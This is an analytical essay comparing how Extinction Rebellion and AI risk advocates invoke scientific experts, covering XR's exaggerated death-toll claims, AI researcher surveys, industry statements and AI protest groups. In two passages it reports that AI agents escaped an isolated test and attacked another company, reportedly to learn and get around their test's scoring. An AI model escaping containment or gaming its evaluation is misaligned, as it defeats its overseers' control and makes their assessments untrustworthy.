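Four scientists assessed Hallam's claim for Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*, and three rejected it. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture, thought that even in the worst case, hunger would kill tens of millions, or at most the low hundreds of millions. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist, knew of no good study showing any substantial probability of six billion deaths.

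Patrick Brown, also a climate scientist, pointed out that projected crop losses are easy to mistake for declines from today's harvests. Researchers usually measure these losses against what farmers would have grown without climate change. If better farming raised yields by 50% and climate change then cut the total by a tenth, farmers would still harvest 35% more per hectare than they do now.

The fourth reviewer was Peter Kalmus, the NASA scientist who later chained himself to a bank. He agreed that science does not predict six billion deaths, but declined to rate the claim. He thought Hallam might have meant the number to illustrate the worst case, which he did not think anyone could confidently rule out, especially if climate change led to nuclear war.

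The IPCC projected serious harm, but far less than Hallam did. In 2014 it judged that climate change and extra carbon dioxide were about as likely as not to reduce global crop yields by 2050, and likely to reduce them later in the century. It expected technology, institutions and policy to affect food security more than climate change would over the following few decades. Its report on land, published the same month as Hallam's interview, cited models in which climate change put 1 million to 183 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050.

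The scale of Hallam's claim had some basis in the work of a climate scientist, John Schellnhuber, who had suggested that extreme warming could reduce the population the Earth can support to one billion. But Schellnhuber was giving a personal judgement about how many people the planet could feed, while Hallam presented a death toll as an established result.

He has since repeated the mistake with a different source. His latest campaign, 4 Billion Dead, takes its name from a 2025 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, which linked 3°C of warming by 2050 to more than four billion deaths. David Armstrong McKay, a climate scientist, checked the figure for climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026). The report had labelled it illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario", and a co-author confirmed that it was not based on any analysis of deaths.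 It was meant to show how a table of climate risks might work. Much of the confusion was probably honest, because newspapers had reported the number as an estimate.

### Twelve years

A more common slogan in 2019 was that the IPCC had given the world 12 years to prevent climate chaos. It came from the IPCC's October 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. In the scenarios that kept warming to about that level, global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The IPCC did not say that climate chaos would become unavoidable if the world missed the 2030 figure.

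The Oxford physicist Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, supported the school strikes for the climate but called the slogan misleading. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, an article for the Oxford Martin School, Allen (2019) also explained that scientists hesitate to criticise environmental slogans because people who want to dismiss climate change altogether seize on their words.

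In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues wanted the IPCC itself to openly challenge the idea of a deadline. Scientists can also correct a movement in private. One IPCC author wrote on a PLOS blog that she had helped XR check new material for its website, and praised the activists' enthusiasm to learn. Private help doesn't harm a movement's public image, but it works only if the people who give interviews use it.

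The corrections did not mean that XR generally misused science. The University of Hamburg's *Telling the Truth, Uniting Behind the Science* describes XR's and the school strikers' use of IPCC reports as an effective form of science communication. That can be true of most of XR's material even though its best-known spokesman was badly wrong about the death toll.

### The Andrew Neil interview

On 9 October 2019, during XR's second large London protest, the BBC presenter Andrew Neil asked the XR spokesperson Zion Lights where the claim about billions of deaths came from. He said the IPCC had no evidence for it and XR was scaring children. According to the University of Bath's *Testing XR's claims*, a blog post that took Neil's side, he unsettled Lights by agreeing with her that climate change was a serious problem, so she could not treat him as a denier. When he asked how Britain could reach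 net zero by 2025, she said that she was not there to offer solutions and that people should listen to experts.

That answer works only if the experts support the claim, and Neil had just cited the experts against it. Lights was also defending a number that XR itself had not agreed on. Eight days later, Extinction Rebellion UK acknowledged in *Today's tube action* (2019) that its members' expectations ranged from deaths in the millions to human extinction.

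Lights later left XR and began to campaign for nuclear power. Hot Air's *Former Extinction Rebellion spokesperson* (2020) reports that she called the interview the turning point. Hot Air is a conservative blog hostile to XR, but if its account is right, XR lost a spokesperson because of the exaggeration.

### What activists say in reply

XR's defenders argue that official assessments understate the worst risks, and they have some evidence. Kalmus told Science Feedback that models had tended to underestimate how fast ice sheets melt. Nobody can calculate the chance that droughts and failed harvests will lead to a major war, so a cautious report may also give such dangers little space.

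They also argue that careful language has failed to convey the danger. Read calls talk of emergency "essential" and "truthful". He cites a campaigner who argues that such talk can move people to act when the threat affects them personally and they can see a way to respond.

Both arguments support warning people about extreme outcomes, but neither supports saying that science predicts six billion deaths. Activists could argue for drastic action without that claim. If the chance of six billion deaths were 1% (an invented figure), the expected number of deaths would be 60 million, which is reason enough for such action. A campaigner who argued this way would have to admit that the probability is a guess, but would not be misreporting the research.

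Scientists disagree about how bleak to sound. *Climate futures* (Finnerty, Piazza and Levine, 2024) analysed interviews with 27 environmentally concerned scientists, nearly half of whom belonged to direct-action groups. One marine ecologist foresaw little but suffering and death. A physics professor thought some groups' rhetoric "too extreme" because it came close to saying it was too late to act.

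### From a finding to a demand

Even a perfectly accurate account of the science could not have settled whether Britain should reach net zero by 2025. Evensen (2019) makes this objection to the school strikers' call to "listen to science" in *The rhetorical limitations of the #FridaysForFuture movement*. He admires the strikes, but regards science as at most a starting point for the ethical and political questions that climate policy raises. According to Sustainability Times, he thinks that people who treat science as the final arbiter misunderstand the role of knowledge in ethical decisions.

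Scientists can estimate how much less warming would result if a country met XR's target and stopped emitting in 2025 instead of 2050, but that estimate does not settle how much hardship people should accept now for the sake of people later.

When the BBC World News interviewer said Hallam was putting a political interpretation on the science, Hallam denied it and compared himself to a doctor telling a patient about a cancer. The comparison supports Evensen's position better than Hallam's, because a doctor can say what the disease will probably do, but the patient decides whether a painful treatment is worth it.

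XR's demand for citizens' assemblies partly answers Evensen, because the assemblies would let ordinary people make some of these decisions. But XR had already chosen the date. Read was more candid about that choice than Hallam, calling 2025 an "impossible demand" meant to change what people considered realistic, so people can judge it as a political strategy.

### The action on the Underground

Scientists would have corrected Hallam's claim even if XR had never blocked a road. Disruption can separately lose a movement support, even among people who believe everything it says. Two departures from XR illustrate the difference. Lights reportedly left after being unable to defend a factual claim. A Cambridge lecturer left over a plan to close Heathrow Airport with drones, which he thought would endanger people and lose public goodwill.

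The clearest example of the second drawback came on 17 October 2019, when XR members climbed onto trains at three stations in east London during the morning rush hour. At Canning Town, commuters dragged two of them off a roof, and one protester kicked out as they did so. Other passengers protected the protesters from a worse beating.

Most of XR had opposed the plan. Left Foot Forward's *Extinction Rebellion supporters voted overwhelmingly against tube shutdown going ahead* (2019) reports that 73% of 3,754 activists who answered an online poll rejected it in all circumstances. People at a large XR gathering in Trafalgar Square also voted against it. But XR let anyone who followed its ten principles act in its name, so a very small group could ignore the majority.

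The dispute continued afterwards, with XR's political strategy group wanting to pause the protests while the national media team kept praising the action. Read apologised on Facebook and called the timing "catastrophically stupid", which a minority of members saw as treachery. The critics inside XR objected to the target, the danger and the timing, but in these accounts none objected to XR's claims about climate science.

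YouGov asked the public about XR earlier that month and then about Canning Town:

| Group | Supported XR's actions, second week of October | More sympathy for the Canning Town protesters than for commuters |
|---|---|---|
| All Britons | 36% | 13% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 41% | 23% |
| Labour voters | 55% | 22% |

The two columns come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show a fall in support. Someone could sympathise with the commuters that morning and still support XR. But even among Labour voters, most of whom backed XR, fewer than one in four sided with the protesters on the train.

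The Neil interview and the Underground action were eight days apart, in the same fortnight of protest, so any harm they did to XR is hard to separate. If a poll at the end of October had found lower trust in XR, it could not have shown whether people objected to the false number or the blocked train. The only comparison available suggests that the interview did little harm on its own. Support for XR was 37% in the first week of October and 36% in the second, when the interview aired. But most Britons probably never saw it.

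### Do exaggerated warnings reduce trust?

Experiments can test the effect of a claim separately from that of a blockade. In a 2011 study, Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the bleak ending increased doubts about global warming. The study was small, and its bleak article was not exaggerated.

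Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, that tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message full of frightening facts did the most to make people share climate information online, but none of the eleven persuaded people to put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees.

In a 2019 study, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction included both a best and a worst case than when it included neither, but including only the worst case did not increase trust. An activist who quotes only the worst case may therefore miss a chance to gain trust, though the experiment does not show that he loses any.

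The closest evidence on failed predictions comes from weather warnings. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt icy roads. They followed the advice less when it had often raised false alarms, but small differences in the number of false alarms had little effect. This suggests that one failed forecast by one activist would do little damage, though a long series could do more. The ten-year period in Hallam's forecast ends in August 2029.

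None of these four experiments tested XR's situation, in which activists attributed a false claim to scientists, who then corrected it. The correction might even protect trust in scientists by showing the public that they do not automatically back the movement's claims.

Surveys show no sign that XR's claims reduced public concern about the climate. In the British government's tracking survey, 74% of people were concerned about climate change in March 2018 and 80% in March 2019. The second survey came before XR's April protests, so Hallam was wrong to tell the BBC that the public had previously had no opinion on the matter. In YouGov's regular poll on the most important issues facing the country, the share naming the environment reached 27% in June 2019, a record at the time, and about 40% during the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021.

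XR probably contributed to the rise in concern in 2019, but Read also credits Greta Thunberg's visit to London, a David Attenborough documentary and unusually hot weather. With so many influences raising concern, a small loss of trust caused by Hallam would not show up in these figures.

### After "We Quit"

XR announced at the start of 2023 that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *WE QUIT*, it promised to put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". Its stated reason was that emissions were still rising after four years of protest, and it did not mention Canning Town or any exaggerated claim. Just Stop Oil mocked the decision in a statement quoted in Inside Climate News' *‘We Quit’* (2023) and carried on blocking roads.

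XR hoped to bring 100,000 people to parliament that April for a protest called The Big One. Tens of thousands came over four days, by the organisers' count. They caused little disruption, and the government did not meet their demands.

XR has not given up civil disobedience. Extinction Rebellion UK's *XRUK 2025-26 Strategy* still describes nonviolent direct action as part of the group's soul, but the group's main aim for those two years was to help local communities organise. Courts are still hearing cases from its earlier protests. In February 2026 a jury acquitted six doctors and nurses who had cracked windows at JP Morgan's London headquarters during the heatwave of July 2022, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn* (2026).

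The movement has changed its tactics more than its view of science. Extinction Rebellion UK's *XRUK Strategy 2025-26* acknowledges that the tactics of 2019 no longer get the same results. It also says that XR carries "a truth based in physics, not politics", which is almost exactly what Hallam told the BBC.

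## What AI experts believe and how AI risk advocates use it

Extinction Rebellion could point to measured warming, but people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are forecasting the effects of machines that nobody has built yet. The experts they cite are therefore mostly offering judgements. These experts include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured computer scientists alive, and many employees of the companies that build AI.

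"Experts are worried about AI" can mean that human extinction is likely enough to deserve attention, that extinction has a specific probability, that very capable systems will arrive soon, or that development should slow or stop. Experts agree fairly broadly that the risk deserves attention, but disagree about how large it is, when very capable systems will arrive, and what to do.

### Who answered the surveys

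The most useful recent survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run such surveys since 2016. It collected the answers for this one in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian publication Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and that about 10% replied.

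That is a low response rate. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presented the previous round, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not bothered to open the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation hid the topic and that it paid participants, so worried researchers had little extra reason to respond.

Even if non-response bias were strong, many experts would still be concerned. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. If non-respondents were only half as likely to hold that view, about 28% of everyone invited would hold it.

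A paper at a top AI conference shows that someone can do machine learning research, but not that they can forecast its effects on civilisation. Other surveys therefore define experts differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 people, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Such a panel will probably be more worried than the field as a whole, because few people would spend two years working on a danger they didn't believe in.

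*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Advocates can take this as a sign that studying the problem makes people worry. The same pattern would also appear if people who were already worried were more likely to study the problem, and a single survey cannot distinguish the two explanations.

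### How likely is extinction?

AI Impacts asks survey respondents how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very high numbers. About a quarter of respondents said 25% or more.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a different survey, from 2019, in which the median was only 2%. The survey's question was how likely an "extremely bad" result was if machines reached human level, so the lower figure is only a rough sign that concern has grown.

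Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares chatbots' estimates with those of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey, reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Climate science would be similarly divided if some specialists denied that people had warmed the planet at all and others blamed them for most of the warming. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

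Most of these researchers therefore think the risk is well above zero, but it is not their main worry. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could write in any answer. AI Impacts criticises a survey of about this size, by O'Donovan and colleagues, for its 4% response rate. The 3% figure is not surprising, though, since someone can put the chance of a disaster at 5% and still worry more about problems that have already arrived.

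The best evidence that researchers want work done on extinction risk is that 72% favoured more AI safety research. But safety research also covers ordinary failures, so this figure doesn't measure support for work on extinction risk specifically.

Some alarming figures concern disasters much smaller than human extinction. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the panel of 272 put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% unless companies and governments adopt more safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very bad cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

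### When might very capable systems arrive?

| Who answered | What they were dating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050 |
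| Leaders of AI companies, in 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |

The AI Impacts dates are the years by which respondents gave even odds. The 56-year gap between them is hard to defend, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers could presumably do every job. The survey team does not know why the answers differ so much. A campaigner could quote 2042 and an opponent could quote 2098, and both would be citing the survey accurately.

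The 2050 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The figure assumes that AI reaches this level before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. The dates for company leaders come from Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the institute's earlier results.

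The panel may be too cautious about the near future. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Within three weeks of the survey's start, an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Academic researchers have had reason for caution because earlier overpromising damaged the field's reputation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says they are still more wary of speculation than others, but now struggle to name a task they are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

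The panel's results are also easy to misquote. In 2025 the institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger misreports this as a 23% chance that the scenario will occur. The institute made the same mistake in its own report and corrected it after a critic pointed it out, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

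### Should development slow down?

The AI Impacts survey asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Neither advocates of a pause nor advocates of faster development could claim majority support from these figures.

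*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also found disagreement about pace. Support for a slowdown may have grown among researchers since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same poll and says that over half favoured slowing or stopping. But the poll had only 103 respondents, so its margin of error would be about ten points even if they were a random sample. Its question was also about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI in general.

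The Cybernews poll came after the danger had become much less theoretical. In July, OpenAI's software agents broke out of an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody has published a survey of comparable size to AI Impacts' conducted since the attack, so it is unclear how many researchers changed their minds.

### Optimists who fear extinction

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is, which seems at odds with their estimates of extinction risk. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, according to Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of its experts and 42% of the public were optimistic about the same period. The public's figures differ so much between the two surveys that wording or sampling must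 matter a good deal, but experts were more optimistic in both.

The Pew and AI Impacts results are compatible. A researcher who gives AI a 70% chance of doing good, a 20% chance of mixed results and a 10% chance of ending in disaster would tell Pew that she expected a positive effect and tell AI Impacts that the risk of disaster was 10%. Pew's question also covered only twenty years, while AI Impacts' general question about extinction had no time limit.

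Many researchers are optimistic about AI but also take the risk of extinction seriously. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

Climate campaigners can use experts' authority more easily than AI risk advocates can, because they can tell people that specialists are more worried than the public is. Some AI experts do think extinction is more likely than the public does, but experts overall are not more worried about the technology.

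### Experts on the payroll

Employees of AI companies see new systems before anyone else, but AI Impacts thinks its survey includes too few of them because the leading companies now publish less. These employees also have money and careers at stake, which could lead them to overstate how powerful AI will become, since that can attract investors and recruits, or to understate the risk of extinction, since talk of it can attract regulators.

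Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the worst scenarios as "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). He thinks companies are drawn to them because they help with hiring. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims by contrast that executives understate the danger in public. According to International Business Times, he says they sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

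Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

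The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's Czech article on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts them at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited interviewees through its own contacts and that its sample includes too many people from safety teams to be representative.

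Resigning is strong evidence that an employee is sincere, as being arrested is for a climate scientist, but a sincere person can still be wrong about the odds of extinction. The employees' testimony is most valuable on what they can observe directly, such as how companies test their models and what executives say in meetings. It is less valuable on the odds of extinction, which no employee can observe.

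### From one sentence to a ban

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of the companies they were worried about, including OpenAI's Sam Altman. It gives no probability, no date and no policy beyond the word "priority", which helps explain how such different people could agree on it.

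Advocates have also cited the surveys, sometimes carelessly. In a popular 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The 2022 survey question had asked about extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment. This was a much smaller distortion than Roger Hallam's claim of six billion deaths, because the number was real and the outcome they omitted would also be a disaster.

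In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement on superintelligence that went much further. It called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely, and strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too.

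This statement calls for a government ban until scientists agree, unlike climate campaigners, who ask governments to act because scientists agree. It makes disagreement among experts the reason for the ban, though such disagreement usually weakens an appeal to authority. Opponents of Golden Rice won in court with a similar argument.

In 2026, the appeals came increasingly from inside AI companies. In July, employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for slower development and for independent outsiders to evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Altman agreed with him. Irving thought this was not enough, because each company could stop without waiting for the others.

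Hinton and Bengio also wrote a paper that September with a group that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A paper by this group is more useful to an advocate than another open letter from people outside the industry, because Pachocki knows what OpenAI is building. But it is still a selected group, so the AI Impacts survey is a better guide to what the field thinks.

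### The case against the alarm

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but rejects their fears about AI. He argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn too little about the physical world from text to reach human-level intelligence. He also says that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe through trial and error, as they did with jet engines.

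LeCun's argument about language models is mainly about timing, and he wants to build other systems without their limits. Safety researchers reply that a machine can be dangerous without any desire to dominate, because more access and fewer restrictions help with almost any task. The July attack is some evidence for this. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's agents joined the attack mainly to find out how their test was scored and get around it. But the attack did not come close to threatening humanity, and OpenAI could learn from it, which also fits LeCun's comparison with jet engines.

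Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models reason unreliably and that companies exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI. He considers human extinction from AI unlikely, but he signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and asked the US Senate for a new agency to oversee AI. Because he doubts AI risk advocates' forecasts but supports some of their demands, it would be misleading to count him simply as their opponent.

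In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Past technologies spread slowly, which gave institutions time to adapt. If they are right, a pause would sacrifice a lot to address a problem that people could manage without one. Their argument depends heavily on AI spreading just as slowly, and companies have been quick to give software agents access to their systems, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

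Others object that the argument skips the steps by which advanced software would kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says in the same report that a virus design is useless unless every stage of making the virus goes right, and that this is why drug design is so hard.

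Xing's point gives reason to think one route to extinction is less likely, but it has less bearing on the others. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a claim of extinction in advance, but researchers can test some of the steps that might lead there, such as whether models deceive their operators or help a novice make a pathogen. An advocate could answer Khlaaf well by naming the test results that would change her mind.

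### Which kind of movement is it?

| | Climate movement | GM crop opponents | West German anti-nuclear movement | AI risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert agreement with the main claim** | Nearly all climate scientists | About one in nine AAAS scientists | A minority, very small at first | Most see some risk of extinction, half put it at 10% or more |
| **Formal assessments** | The IPCC supports the claim | Scientific academies reject it | Official reviews accepted some objections | The International AI Safety Report leaves it open |
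| **Experts on the other side** | Very few | Most scientists, public and corporate | Most state and industry experts | Many academics and some industry staff |
| **Demands beyond what experts endorse** | Some, such as net zero by 2025 | Most, such as bans | An immediate end to nuclear power | A ban or long pause, but not more safety research |

AI risk advocates invoke expert consensus when they say that extinction is a real enough possibility to deserve serious work, but there is no consensus on any particular probability or date. Some advocates make claims that most experts reject. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Scripps News that the death of everyone was "the most likely outcome". The median researcher surveyed put the chance of that or something similar at 10%. The book's claim applies only if someone builds superhuman AI with present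 methods, which the survey question did not assume, but the gap is too wide for this to explain it fully.

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC report is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026 with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. It reviews the evidence on loss of control but says that experts disagree about how likely it is, and it recommends no particular policies. Advocates can cite it to argue that the danger deserves study, and sceptics to argue that the question is open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a consensus about what researchers should study, so it doesn't settle how dangerous AI is either.

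Climate campaigners could tell the public to distrust the few dissenting scientists because oil companies had paid some of them. West German campaigners made a similar argument about experts from the nuclear industry. AI risk advocates, by contrast, rely on the industry's own experts, while several of the best-known sceptics work at universities or at institutes that criticise the industry. A sceptic can therefore accuse the advocates of spreading corporate marketing. The accusation is weaker against people such as Coxon, who gave up a job, and Bengio, who works at a university.

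A movement demanding more safety research would have the support of 72% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey. A movement demanding somewhat slower development would have the support of about a third, and possibly more by now. The survey did not ask about a ban on superintelligence, but only 9% wanted a much slower pace, so a ban probably had little support in 2024. Climate campaigners also demand more than the science can establish, but they start from much firmer agreement about the facts.

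Expert support for AI risk advocates therefore depends on the claim. On their mildest claim, they resemble the climate movement, though experts are less certain about the problem. On their stronger claims, they resemble the West German opponents of nuclear power, who had the support of qualified scientists but not of a majority. The main difference is that the West German movement had to build institutes before officials would listen to its experts, while AI risk advocates had some of the most respected people in the field from the start. Their position has little in common with that of GM food opponents, because no comparable majority of AI researchers rejects the possibility of catastrophe.

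Some people protest against AI for reasons that don't depend on how likely AI researchers think extinction is. Residents who oppose a data centre usually object to its noise or its use of water and electricity, and illustrators object to companies training models on their work without permission. Others fear for their jobs. These protesters may cite engineers, lawyers or economists.

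## Blockades, hunger strikes and violence over AI

The largest marches about the danger of advanced AI have drawn only a few hundred people, but their organisers already disagree about tactics, much as climate campaigners do. The four most prominent groups differ in what they allow or encourage their members to do.

| Group | Main tactics | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Lawful protest and lobbying | A pause in developing the most advanced AI |
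| Stop the AI Race | Marches and a regular presence outside Anthropic | Every company head promises to pause if all the others do |
| Stop AI | Blocking the entrances of AI companies | An end to the development of such systems |
| Pull the Plug | Interrupting industry events | Citizens' assemblies with legal force |

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation under the same name. The movement's radical flank began with two early members, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who wanted to engage in civil disobedience. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Elmore expelled them and that they founded Stop AI in 2024.

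Pull the Plug started in London around the beginning of 2026. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded Extinction Rebellion (XR), and the group shares XR's demand for citizens' assemblies. Pull the Plug has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to a Guardian article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. In the autumn, members unfurled a banner and shouted during a hotel dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak.

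PauseAI organised a lawful march with this more disruptive group in February 2026. By October Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, was calling the kind of direct action climate protesters take on roads "extremely counterproductive". In the Austrian experiment on climate protest, moderates gained from a radical flank only if they publicly distanced themselves from it. That finding suggests PauseAI would benefit more from criticism like Fournes's than from the shared march.

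### Who turns up

| Date in 2026 | City | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens |

The London estimate comes from Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and PauseAI (2026) also counted more than 300. Pull the Plug put the total for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, at 500. The other figures are from Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Police arrested more than 1,000 people at XR's London climate protests in April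 2019, which is more than have attended any of these marches.

The September march was much smaller than the one in July, even though it came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The day of the week may explain part of the difference, since 17 September was a Thursday and 11 July a Saturday.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race. He originally demanded that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does. This requires very little of any single company, since it can carry on as before until the others agree. In January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and he said "I think so". That is some progress for the campaign, but it doesn't commit DeepMind to anything until someone works out how the companies would check on one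 another.

By September the marchers were also calling for an international treaty and for San Francisco's mayor to declare an AI state of emergency, and urging employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit.

Many of the marchers had worries besides extinction. *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Hunter Glenn said he had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer adopted AI tools, though he was more worried about civilisation. Others on the July march complained about rents and the environment. In London, illustrators came because AI companies had used their work, and people often mentioned the water that data centres consume.

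### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A few days later, Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi ended his strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025).

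A hunger strike is lawful and blocks nobody's way, so it is radical mainly because it endangers the person fasting. Capstick and colleagues valued scientists' willingness to take personal risks in civil disobedience as proof of their sincerity, and a hunger strike is a purer case of this. The strikers also appealed to authority, with Trazzi writing that "experts are warning us" about the race to build more powerful systems.

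*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the strikes got a fair amount of press coverage but that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded. Trazzi had demanded that DeepMind pause if everyone else did, and he later made this the central demand of Stop the AI Race. The fast may therefore have helped the movement by publicising a new organiser, even though it did not persuade DeepMind.

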